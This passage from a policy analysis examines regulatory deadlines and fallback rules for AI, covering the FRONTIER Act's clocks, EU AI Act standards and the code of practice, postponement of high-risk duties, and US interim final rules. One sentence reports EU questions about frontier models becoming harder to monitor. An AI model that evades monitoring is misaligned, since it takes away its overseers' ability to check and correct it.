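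The toy-safety approach has a more basic problem for frontier AI, because F963 was a good standard when Congress adopted it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure how dangerous a model is. Automatic updates would help only if the committee found a way to measure this. The approach looks more promising for narrower subjects with established practice, such as protecting model weights from theft.

### Waiting periods

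A waiting period needs no technical content, because the company only has to notify the regulator and then wait a fixed time. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He had complained in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, and a waiting period addresses this by slowing the developer down.

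The most important detail is what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under the 1938 American drug law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more data. Each new submission restarted the 60 days. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress changed the default that year, and companies now need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug. Similarly, from 1976 a manufacturer could go ahead with a new industrial chemical after 90 days if the EPA did nothing, but since 2016 the EPA has had to reach a decision on each one.

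Both changes removed the risk that a busy regulator would let something dangerous through by accident, but they also made the regulator's delays expensive for companies with harmless products. A 60-to-90-day wait that ends in permission would burden companies less and would suit a government with few people able to judge a frontier model. Such a government would also learn less from the wait, though, so the law would need to require companies to give testers access to the model from the first day.

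Somebody also has to decide which models count as "much stronger". A training compute threshold is easy to check, but a developer can make a model much more capable without crossing it. A benchmark threshold would require a committee to agree on the benchmarks, which is the problem the waiting period was meant to avoid. A legislature could instead apply the wait to every model above a fixed size and accept some pointless delays.

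### The clocks in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) shows how these choices look in an AI bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. Kelley's (2026) *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. In mid-September, Trahan helped lead a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. In September, LegiScan's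 *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the July referral as the bill's latest action. The bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when its term ends.

The bill sorts developers by size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

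A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would administer nearly all of the bill. Section 3 gives this official 180 days to issue rules on what a frontier AI framework must contain, on licensing the outside organisations that will assess the largest developers, and on which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls these deadlines "180-day clocks", but the bill attaches no consequence to missing them. The official would have little slack, because the bill requires the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure and the official would first have to set up an office. The bill creates the post in a definition and authorises no money for it, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

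So the question is which duties would still apply if the Under Secretary did nothing.

| Provision | Applies to | Starts | If the Under Secretary does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | On enactment | Applies |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | All frontier developers | On enactment | No channel for filing them |
| Published framework | Large developers | After one year | Applies, using the bill's own list |
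| Yearly audit against the framework | Large developers | After one year | Applies |
| Registration | Large developers | After one year | No form to file |
| Assessment by a licensed organisation | Very large developers | One year after the first licence | Never starts |
| Limits on state law | States | On enactment | Apply |

The framework duty in section 4 is a real statutory default. After a year, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains several things, including how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. A third party must then check every year whether the company follows its framework. None of this depends on the section 3 rules. But the default is weak because the company chooses its own thresholds, so a developer with lax thresholds and good records would pass the audit.

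The rules might help less than the sponsors expect. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, frameworks must meet the minimum requirements in section 3. But section 4 contains no such condition, and its penalty of up to $1 million a day covers only violations of section 4, so a developer could argue that it owes no penalty for ignoring the minimum requirements. This looks like a drafting error that a short amendment would fix.

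Incident reporting is more fragile. Developers must report through a mechanism that the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up, and they have nowhere to send reports until it exists. Only the separate duty to tell the police within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury works without the new office. Registration has the opposite problem. After a year, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement in a form that the Under Secretary prescribes. If the Under Secretary prescribed no form, every large developer would be breaking the law through no fault of its own. A court would probably decline to enforce this unintended ban.

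The largest gap is in section 5. It requires very large developers to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions are adequate, which goes further than the yearly audit. But this duty begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with capacity for the work. If the licensing rules are issued on time and the first licence follows six months later, developers have until two years after enactment to hire an assessor. The first report could take another six months. At the recent pace of one frontier model every 49 days, a laboratory would release about 15 models in the first two years.

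The first licence could easily take longer. Before granting one, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to measure that. A conscientious official might refuse every applicant for years, and an official who disliked the scheme could do the same without missing a deadline, because the 180-day limit applies only to the rules. Congress's audit office would report every year on the market for assessors, so the delay would at least be public.

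Anthropic's June proposal handled this better. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That deadline also depends on rules being in place, but not on a regulator approving an evaluator.

The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds for coverage but may not lower them. This makes some sense for revenue and spending because of inflation, but very little for compute. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's frontier models, only Congress could bring it under the Act.

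Meanwhile, section 9 would immediately stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. The federal framework duty would start a year later and the assessment duty might never start, so for a while developers could have lighter duties than they do now. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft whose limits on the states would have ended after three years. The limits in the July bill have no end date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar imbalance in OpenAI's policy proposal, which specifies the limits on state law far more fully than the measurement methods and assessors that the rest of the proposal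 depends on.

The 1990 food-labelling law avoided this problem. States kept the power to set their own nutrition labels until the federal nutrition rules took effect, so there was no gap between the two.

Under the bill, states could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. This keeps an older fallback in place, since a negligence case over an AI accident could presumably go ahead. Section 8 also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a single model in an emergency.

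### Crude rules and hurried agencies

The usual objection to hammers is that they make agencies rush to meet deadlines. An agency with a ban about to take effect will publish whatever it has, and will take staff off problems that may be more serious but have no hammer. The 1992 judgment against the EPA's waste rule gives this some support. The default is also likely to be crude, because legislators have to write it years in advance, without the information the agency is supposed to gather. For AI, they would be guessing about models several generations away.

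Supporters reply that a crude default is useful because nobody wants it to take effect. Companies that can gain from delay have little reason to help a regulator finish a rule, but if they face a ban without one, they hand over data and press for a workable rule. The waste programme is good evidence for this, especially compared with the EPA's ordinary deadlines, of which it met 14%, though Congress was also watching that programme more closely than most.

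A harsh default does not always work, however. In 2011 Congress set up automatic cuts to federal spending that were meant to be so unattractive that both parties would agree on something better. They failed to agree, and the cuts took effect on 1 March 2013. A harsh default fails if the people who have to agree care more about not giving way than about avoiding it. It also fails if everyone expects the legislature to back down, as AI companies reasonably could after Europe postponed its high-risk requirements.

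In the base case of the break-even test, the rule was worth a net $0.2 million a month, so an agency that delivers it 24 months late costs the public $4.8 million. Suppose a harsh default, such as a ban on new releases, would do $5 million a month of net damage. A hammer with that default is better than a bare deadline only if the ban lasts less than about a month on average. If the default is instead the agency's own proposed rule, and that rule is half as good as the final one, the public loses only $2.4 million even if the agency takes the full 24 months. The milder hammer puts less pressure on the agency but does much less damage if the agency is still late.

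The land-disposal ban was a reasonable gamble because Congress already thought that burying untreated waste was the worst way to get rid of it. There is no such agreement about releasing frontier models. A default for AI should therefore be something a legislature would accept for several years, which makes the food-labelling clause the better precedent. But if an agency never publishes a proposal, there is nothing to turn into a rule, so the statute needs its own short list for that case, as section 4 of the FRONTIER Act has for frameworks.

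Section 5 could have a similar backstop without much redrafting. The assessment duty could start 18 months after enactment, regardless of what the Under Secretary has done. If no licensed organisation existed by then, the independent auditor that section 4 already requires would publish an opinion on whether the company's framework is adequate. These opinions would vary in quality, since the auditors would have no agreed method either. But developers would be paying for them, so they would have a good reason to want the licensing rules finished.

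## Europe's substitutes for missing standards

The EU's AI Act includes two substitutes in case standards come late. The European Commission can write technical requirements called common specifications, and developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice. The code has been in use since August 2025. The Commission has not written a common specification for AI. When the standards for high-risk systems did not arrive, the EU instead postponed the duties for those systems.

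### Common specifications

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page sets two conditions, both of which must hold. First, the Commission must have asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and the bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, delivered something other than what the Commission asked for, or delivered a standard that neglects fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect one "within a reasonable period". The article does not define a reasonable period.

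Under the second condition, the Commission can't act on a missed deadline alone if the standard seems close. But it can act after the committee has finished. For example, if a standard on bias had a test that ignored disabled applicants, the Commission could decline to cite it and write its own.

Before drafting a specification, the Commission has to tell a committee of member-state representatives that it thinks the conditions hold. It must also consult the AI Act's advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics. The standards bodies are permanent members of that forum, so they have a say in the specification that would substitute for their own standards. The member states then vote on the text under the EU's examination procedure, and a clear majority against can block it. A member state that later finds the specification inadequate can ask the Commission to amend it.

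A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company that departs from the specification must "duly justify" that its own solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level. For example, if a specification prescribed a bias test for CV-sorting software, a firm that preferred its own test would have to show that it was at least as good. The Act requires no such comparison from a firm that ignores a harmonised standard, so common specifications are less voluntary than harmonised standards.

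The Commission has used common specifications in other fields. In 2022 it adopted them for high-risk diagnostic tests, including HIV tests, to set out how manufacturers must check that a test detects infected samples. Diagnostic tests were a good subject because laboratories already agreed on how to measure their accuracy, but no such method exists for much of what the AI Act requires.

Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the specification, or the parts that cover the same requirements. Article 41 provides no changeover period, so a firm that had built its testing around the specification could lose its presumption of conformity on the day of the repeal, unless the repealing act allowed more time. This raises K, the one-off cost of setting up and switching in the break-even test.

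### The code of practice for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Article 53 requires its developer, which the Act calls the provider, to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

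The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025 without a harmonised standard. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until such a standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission could impose common rules if the code was unfinished by 2 August 2025 or if its AI Office, the department that supervises these models, found it inadequate. This was a mild hammer clause because the Commission did not have to act, but it gave companies that wanted to influence the content a reason to do so while the code was still a draft.

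The AI Office began the process in September 2024, and close to a thousand participants joined. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, did the writing. They led four working groups and produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. After each draft they collected written comments and held meetings, including separate workshops for model developers. No participant had a vote, and the experts did not need consensus. This probably explains most of why the code took a little over nine months, when a European standard typically takes three years. The drafters also had a fixed date on which the duties would begin.

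The code of practice missed its May deadline by ten weeks. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025), and declared it adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties began. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

About 25 companies had signed the code of practice by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, complained that the code put a "disproportionate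 burden on AI providers". Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has warned that they may get more requests for information.

#### What the code is worth in law

Article 56 of the AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code of practice by a formal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. According to the amending regulation's preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity.

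This probably makes little difference in a company's dealings with the Commission. The Commission alone enforces the duties on models, and it would have trouble fining a company for following a code it had declared adequate. The difference could matter more in a damages suit, because the Commission's opinion would not bind a judge.

The amendment also left the backstop in Article 56 unclear. The power to impose common rules still mentions 2 August 2025, when the code was finished and adequate. If the code became outdated, a company could argue that the power had expired. The legislators could have copied the similar backstop in Article 50, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and sets no date.

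The Act requires the Commission to request a harmonised standard for general-purpose models "without undue delay", but it had not done so by October 2026, according to the implementation timeline kept by the European Parliament's research service. Without a request, the first condition of Article 41 can't be met, so the Commission can't adopt common specifications for models either. The code, which the Act describes as a stopgap, has therefore become the only detailed European rulebook for frontier AI. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a standard.

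#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand information, run its own evaluations, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That grace period covers less and less of what people use, since the leading laboratories replace their best models every few months.

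The amending regulation also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, such as a laboratory's own chatbot. The office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. In an open letter, three policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers,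 urged the EU to go further, up to fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Fines will do little to fix that unless the AI Office has people who can check the declarations.

### From a missed deadline to fixed dates

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so their joint committee started work from a draft that legislators were still changing. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the committee couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, because the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

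The committee missed its first deadline of April 2025. In June the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August. This was unrealistic because no draft had reached the public enquiry, which alone takes 12 weeks. The quality management draft was the first to reach it, on 30 October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards.

On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the main high-risk duties were due to start, the Commission proposed to postpone them. Its bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, tied the start to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. Once the Commission confirmed that these were ready, the duties would apply after six months to stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and after 12 months to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. If the confirmation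 never came, the duties would start anyway on a "long-stop" date.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament rejected the conditional clock and kept only the final dates.

| | Original Act | November 2025 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
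| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The two institutions reached a deal in early May 2026 and completed their votes in June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The delay lasts longer than 16 months for some products. Article 111 of the AI Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The amending regulation clarifies that selling a single unit in time is enough to exempt the whole model. CV-sorting software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a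 bad incentive to launch before the deadline and avoid large improvements afterwards.

### Where the drafts stand

By late 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. It passed its formal vote in June, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. The Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the original request. The other standards were still in development in October.

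Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the position of each draft in July. EN 18286 was cited just under nine months after its enquiry ended. The last column of the table applies the same pace to the other drafts, assuming the enquiries on bias and data opened in September as planned.

| Standard | State of work | Citation at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited 14 October 2026 | – |
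| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Enquiry due to close 30 July 2026 | April 2027 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Enquiry due to close 30 July 2026 | April 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry due to close 20 August 2026 | May 2027 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Enquiry planned for September 2026 | August or September 2027 |
| Data quality (prEN 18284) | Enquiry planned for September 2026 | August or September 2027 |

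These dates are optimistic. A quality management standard mostly describes company procedures, which are easier to agree on than how much bias is too much. CEN's ordinary timetable allows about 14 months after the enquiry, not counting citation. At that speed, the bias standard would arrive in early 2028, after the duties have begun. Even on the faster schedule, a hiring-software firm would have about three months to apply it.

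The committee will face other pressure besides speed. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why the conditional clock lost

The preamble to the amending regulation justifies the later dates by citing delays in standards, common specifications, guidance and the setting up of national authorities. It does not explain why the dates are fixed, but the Commission's proposal to make them depend on the readiness of compliance tools had obvious drawbacks. A company would not have known when its duties began until six months beforehand. The Commission would also have had to decide when its own tools were good enough, and companies could have disputed whether guidelines adequately replaced a missing standard.

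Industry groups disagreed on the design. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that CCIA Europe proposed fixed deadlines on the same dates that became law. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties tied to the availability of standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The difference makes sense, because a large company can use its own lawyers and engineers to prepare for a known date, while a small firm may be unable to start until it has standards or guidance to follow.

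The choice probably changed the dates very little. To bring the duties forward, the Commission would have had to confirm that the tools were ready before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems and before 2 August 2027 for AI in products. If the bias and data standards arrive in August or September 2027, both long-stop dates would have applied anyway, unless the Commission had accepted guidelines or its own specifications instead.

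#### What each clock does to a committee

The two designs give a standards committee different incentives to finish on time. Many of its experts work for companies that will have to comply. Under a conditional clock, each month of delay in the last necessary standard gives those companies another month without duties, up to the long-stop date. An expert can cause such a delay just by asking for another round of comments. Under a fixed date, the same delay leaves a company with less time to prepare and perhaps without a presumption of conformity when the duties start.

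A missing standard can also keep a company from using a cheaper assessment procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the maker of a product containing high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the technical requirements for high-risk AI. Toy makers, for example, would otherwise need an outside assessor, so they should want the committee to finish the standards.

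The effect on consumer groups is the opposite. If the law applies only once standards are ready, a group that opposes a weak draft risks postponing the protection it wants. A fixed date lets the group hold out for a better text without delaying the law. Holding out may improve the standard but could also slow the committee down.

A fixed date only has these effects if people believe it will hold. The original August 2026 date was also fixed, and the committee missed it by a wide margin. Its approach did seem to help, since CEN and CENELEC adopted their exceptional measures about nine months before it. A month later, the Commission proposed to postpone the date. Companies could reasonably conclude that missing standards lead to a postponement, in which case a fixed date works like a conditional clock with no long stop.

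The amending regulation could have reduced this risk by requiring the Commission to adopt common specifications for any subject that still lacked a standard by, say, mid-2027. Its preamble only calls on the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time".

### Why the Commission did not write its own specifications

Commission officials told EU lawmakers that the Commission was not considering common specifications despite the delays, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. The law suggests several reasons.

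Article 41 only began to apply on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 41*), the day the main high-risk duties were supposed to start. Even if the Commission had prepared a text in advance, companies would have received the official version when they already had to comply. The legislators evidently designed the substitute for a delay that appeared after the law began to apply, and did not expect one that was obvious a year earlier.

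The second condition was also a problem. From late 2025 the committee had drafts in or close to public enquiry, so the Commission would have struggled to argue that no standard would appear within a reasonable period. The advisory forum that the Commission must consult was also barely working. According to Uuk, it did not hold its second meeting until 16 November 2026, when it elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure.

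The Commission also has no better answer than the committee on how much bias is acceptable, and it would have needed advice from many of the same experts. Those experts would have had to write two documents at once, the first of which would lapse when the second was ready. Postponement was much easier because it needed a vote but no technical decisions, and most of the affected companies favoured it.

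These reasons are weaker now that Article 41 applies, the August 2025 deadline has passed and the forum exists. The citation of EN 18286 doesn't rule out common specifications, because they cover the technical requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter. That standard covers quality management, which belongs to Section 3. If the bias draft is still in trouble in early 2027, the Commission could turn the committee's latest text into a specification. It would need to start then to leave time for the consultation and the vote and to give companies at least a few months before December.

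These rules may change again. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on European standardisation, which Articles 40 and 41 both rely on.

### The dispute over postponement

Business groups mostly welcomed the delay. Their best argument is that compliance without standards costs more and achieves less, because each company has to guess what the Act requires and may have to start again when the standard appears. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

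The Commission did not estimate the harm the delay would do to others. Niestadt reports that it carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". In the break-even test, this means counting a rule's costs but not the harm it prevents. A job applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 can still use existing laws against discrimination, but will have more trouble proving the case without the records that the AI Act would have required.

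The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and said the changes went far beyond "targeted modification". Civil society groups and trade unions had asked the Commission not to reopen the Act at all. However, consumer groups do not oppose the standards themselves. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped write EN 18286 and expects it to strengthen safeguards against unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

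Legal criticism has also come from the opposite direction. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, only delaying the same excessive requirements until December 2027. She is right that a delay alone doesn't fix a badly drafted duty. But it can help if the committee uses the time to finish the standards, because much of the burden comes from not knowing what the duties require.

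A stronger criticism is that the EU postponed all the high-risk duties together. Some of them, such as those on accuracy and biased data, depend heavily on missing standards, but others mostly require a company to write things down. Firms can keep logs, document a system and name a person to oversee it without an agreed measure of fairness, although a standard would make the records easier to compare. The legislators could have started those duties in August 2026, perhaps with lower fines in the first year, and delayed the rest. By December 2027, regulators would have had more than a year of records from real systems, which would have helped the committee decide what the harder standards should contain.

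## Interim final rules and emergency rules

The European Union had no quick way to make a substitute binding when its AI standards ran late, but an American agency can issue an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency asks for their comments. The agency usually relies on the good cause exception in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules. The exception lets it skip the proposal stage if notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read those words narrowly, so an agency would probably lose if its only reason was a slow standards committee, though it might win if something dangerous had just happened.

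### The procedure in six steps

The most practical checklist is *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that studies government procedure and whose recommendations are not binding. Together, the document and the case law give an agency six steps.

1. Find the authority. The agency needs a statute that gives it power over the subject. Good cause excuses it from a procedure, never from needing that power.
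2. Choose the ground. The Conference recommends an interim final rule when prior comment is impracticable or contrary to the public interest. When comment is merely unnecessary, it prefers a direct final rule, which takes effect only if nobody sends a significant objection.
3. Document the facts behind the urgency. If there is time, the agency should talk to the people affected before it decides, partly because those talks may show that it could take comments after all.
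4. Publish the rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The notice should label the rule as interim, explain the ground and the reasons, and give the effective date. The Conference asks for an expiry date only if the rule has one, but an agency that wants a provisional rule should set one.
5. Take comments for at least 30 days, and in most cases at least 60. People should be able to comment on the claim of good cause as well as on the rule. If officials hold private meetings with companies during this stage, they should disclose them.
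6. Finish. The agency publishes a new final rule that answers the significant comments and confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one.

Good cause can also lift two waiting periods. A new rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a "major" rule, which roughly means one with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more.

An agency looking for authority should check whether the statute itself requires notice or a hearing, because the good cause exception is unavailable if it does. A law that tells an agency to follow the APA's rulemaking section keeps the exception available, but one that calls for rules "after notice and opportunity for comment" may not. It would help if the sponsors of a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which requires notice and comment for its main rules, stated whether the exception applies.

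### When courts accept good cause

#### A company in trouble and a fund running low

In 2001 the EPA told makers of heavy diesel engines to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by 95% by 2010. Most spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that worked. Navistar chose a different one that did not meet the limit, and kept selling engines by using emission credits it had saved. In October 2011 it warned the EPA that the credits would run out during 2012. The following January, without taking comments, the EPA issued an interim final rule that let a manufacturer pay $1,919 per engine to sell engines emitting up to two and a half times the limit.

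Navistar's competitors sued. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, rejected the EPA's arguments on all three grounds.

- Impracticable: the rule met no threat to safety, the environment or national security. The only emergency was to Navistar's profits, and Navistar had made its own choices.
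- Unnecessary: this covers routine rules that nobody much cares about, and the competitors cared a great deal. The EPA also argued that the rule was only temporary. The judges replied that if this were enough, agencies could issue short rules for any plausible reason.
- Contrary to the public interest: the EPA had said that skipping comments would do the public no harm. The judges said it had the test backwards, because an agency has to show that taking comments would do harm.

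The EPA was already preparing a final rule through notice and comment when it lost in court. It issued that rule three months later, with higher penalties, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) recounted in a later case. The interim rule had lasted less than five months. According to Justia's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC, et al. v. EPA* (2013), the court found that the EPA had not given adequate notice of one of the changes it made while developing the final rule.

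Two years later, a court rejected an agency's claim that a threat to public money justified skipping public comment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that pays companies by the minute to caption phone calls for people with hearing loss. One provider, Sorenson, gave away phones with the captions switched on, and the fund's costs jumped. In January 2013 the FCC issued interim rules that required captions to be off by default and made people with free or cheap phones get a professional to certify their hearing loss. It said the fund might otherwise run out. In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit found this plausible but unproved. The FCC had not said when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it could not raise contributions for a while. The judges also refused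 to defer to the agency on whether it had good cause to skip comment, though they would defer to reasonable findings of fact.

#### A danger to life

Courts are more willing to let agencies skip prior comment when lives are at risk. In January 2003, 16 months after the 11 September attacks, two agencies issued rules without prior comment that automatically revoked a pilot's licence if the new Transportation Security Administration judged the pilot a security threat. Two Saudi pilots correctly objected that the Federal Aviation Administration could already revoke licences, but it was not required to do so. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), accepting that delay might leave a dangerous person with a licence.

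In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government enforce an interim final rule that required COVID-19 vaccination for health care workers whose employers took Medicare or Medicaid money. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the health secretary had cited the Delta variant and the coming winter. The Court did not think the two months the secretary took to prepare the rule disproved the emergency.

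Courts have ruled similarly in other cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites a court that accepted helicopter safety rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Economic harm is occasionally enough too, as when a sudden court ruling threatened to disrupt poultry producers across the country. Judges usually want a specific harm that the agency can document, though, rather than a general appeal to safety.

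#### Delay, deadlines and small staffs

An agency can't justify an emergency rule with urgency that its own delay created. The Congressional Research Service reports cases in which delays of six to eight months undermined an agency's claim of an emergency, and one in which an agency had waited two years. The pilot rules show that there is no fixed limit, though the Transportation Security Administration had some excuse for its delay because it was only founded in November 2001.

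Courts have also held that a statutory deadline, a shortage of staff and a wish to end legal uncertainty sooner are each too weak on their own, though such reasons can be enough in combination. An appeals court accepted good cause where a 1981 law had imposed a complicated set of rules and short deadlines on an office with three full-time employees. A new AI office might well face similar constraints.

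#### Rules that people would race to avoid

In rare cases, announcing a proposed rule does harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts let the government skip public comment on price controls because sellers would have rushed to raise prices if they had known a freeze was coming. The D.C. Circuit later rejected the same argument for a rule on gas pipelines, because companies could not plan and build a pipeline during a comment period.

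A release of an AI model falls somewhere between the two. A laboratory could release a finished model within days to get ahead of a ban, but it could not finish a half-trained one that quickly. An agency making this argument would need evidence that particular models were ready to release. The argument is much weaker for a duty to report or keep records, because a company gains little from rushing to act before the duty takes effect.

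#### What a final rule repairs

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul Home v. Pennsylvania* (2020) made the last of the six steps much more valuable. In 2017, three federal departments issued interim final rules that exempted employers with religious or moral objections from providing contraceptive coverage. They issued final rules after receiving more than 56,000 comments on the religious exemption. A lower court blocked the final rules, partly because the departments had never published a document called a proposed rule and the court doubted they had considered the comments with an open mind.

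The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It held that an interim rule gives adequate notice for the final rule, whatever its label, if it contains what a proposal must contain and asks for comments. It also held that the APA does not include a test of open-mindedness. Critics can fairly say that the ruling gives an agency little reason to reconsider an interim rule, since the agency has already made up its mind and companies have already complied.

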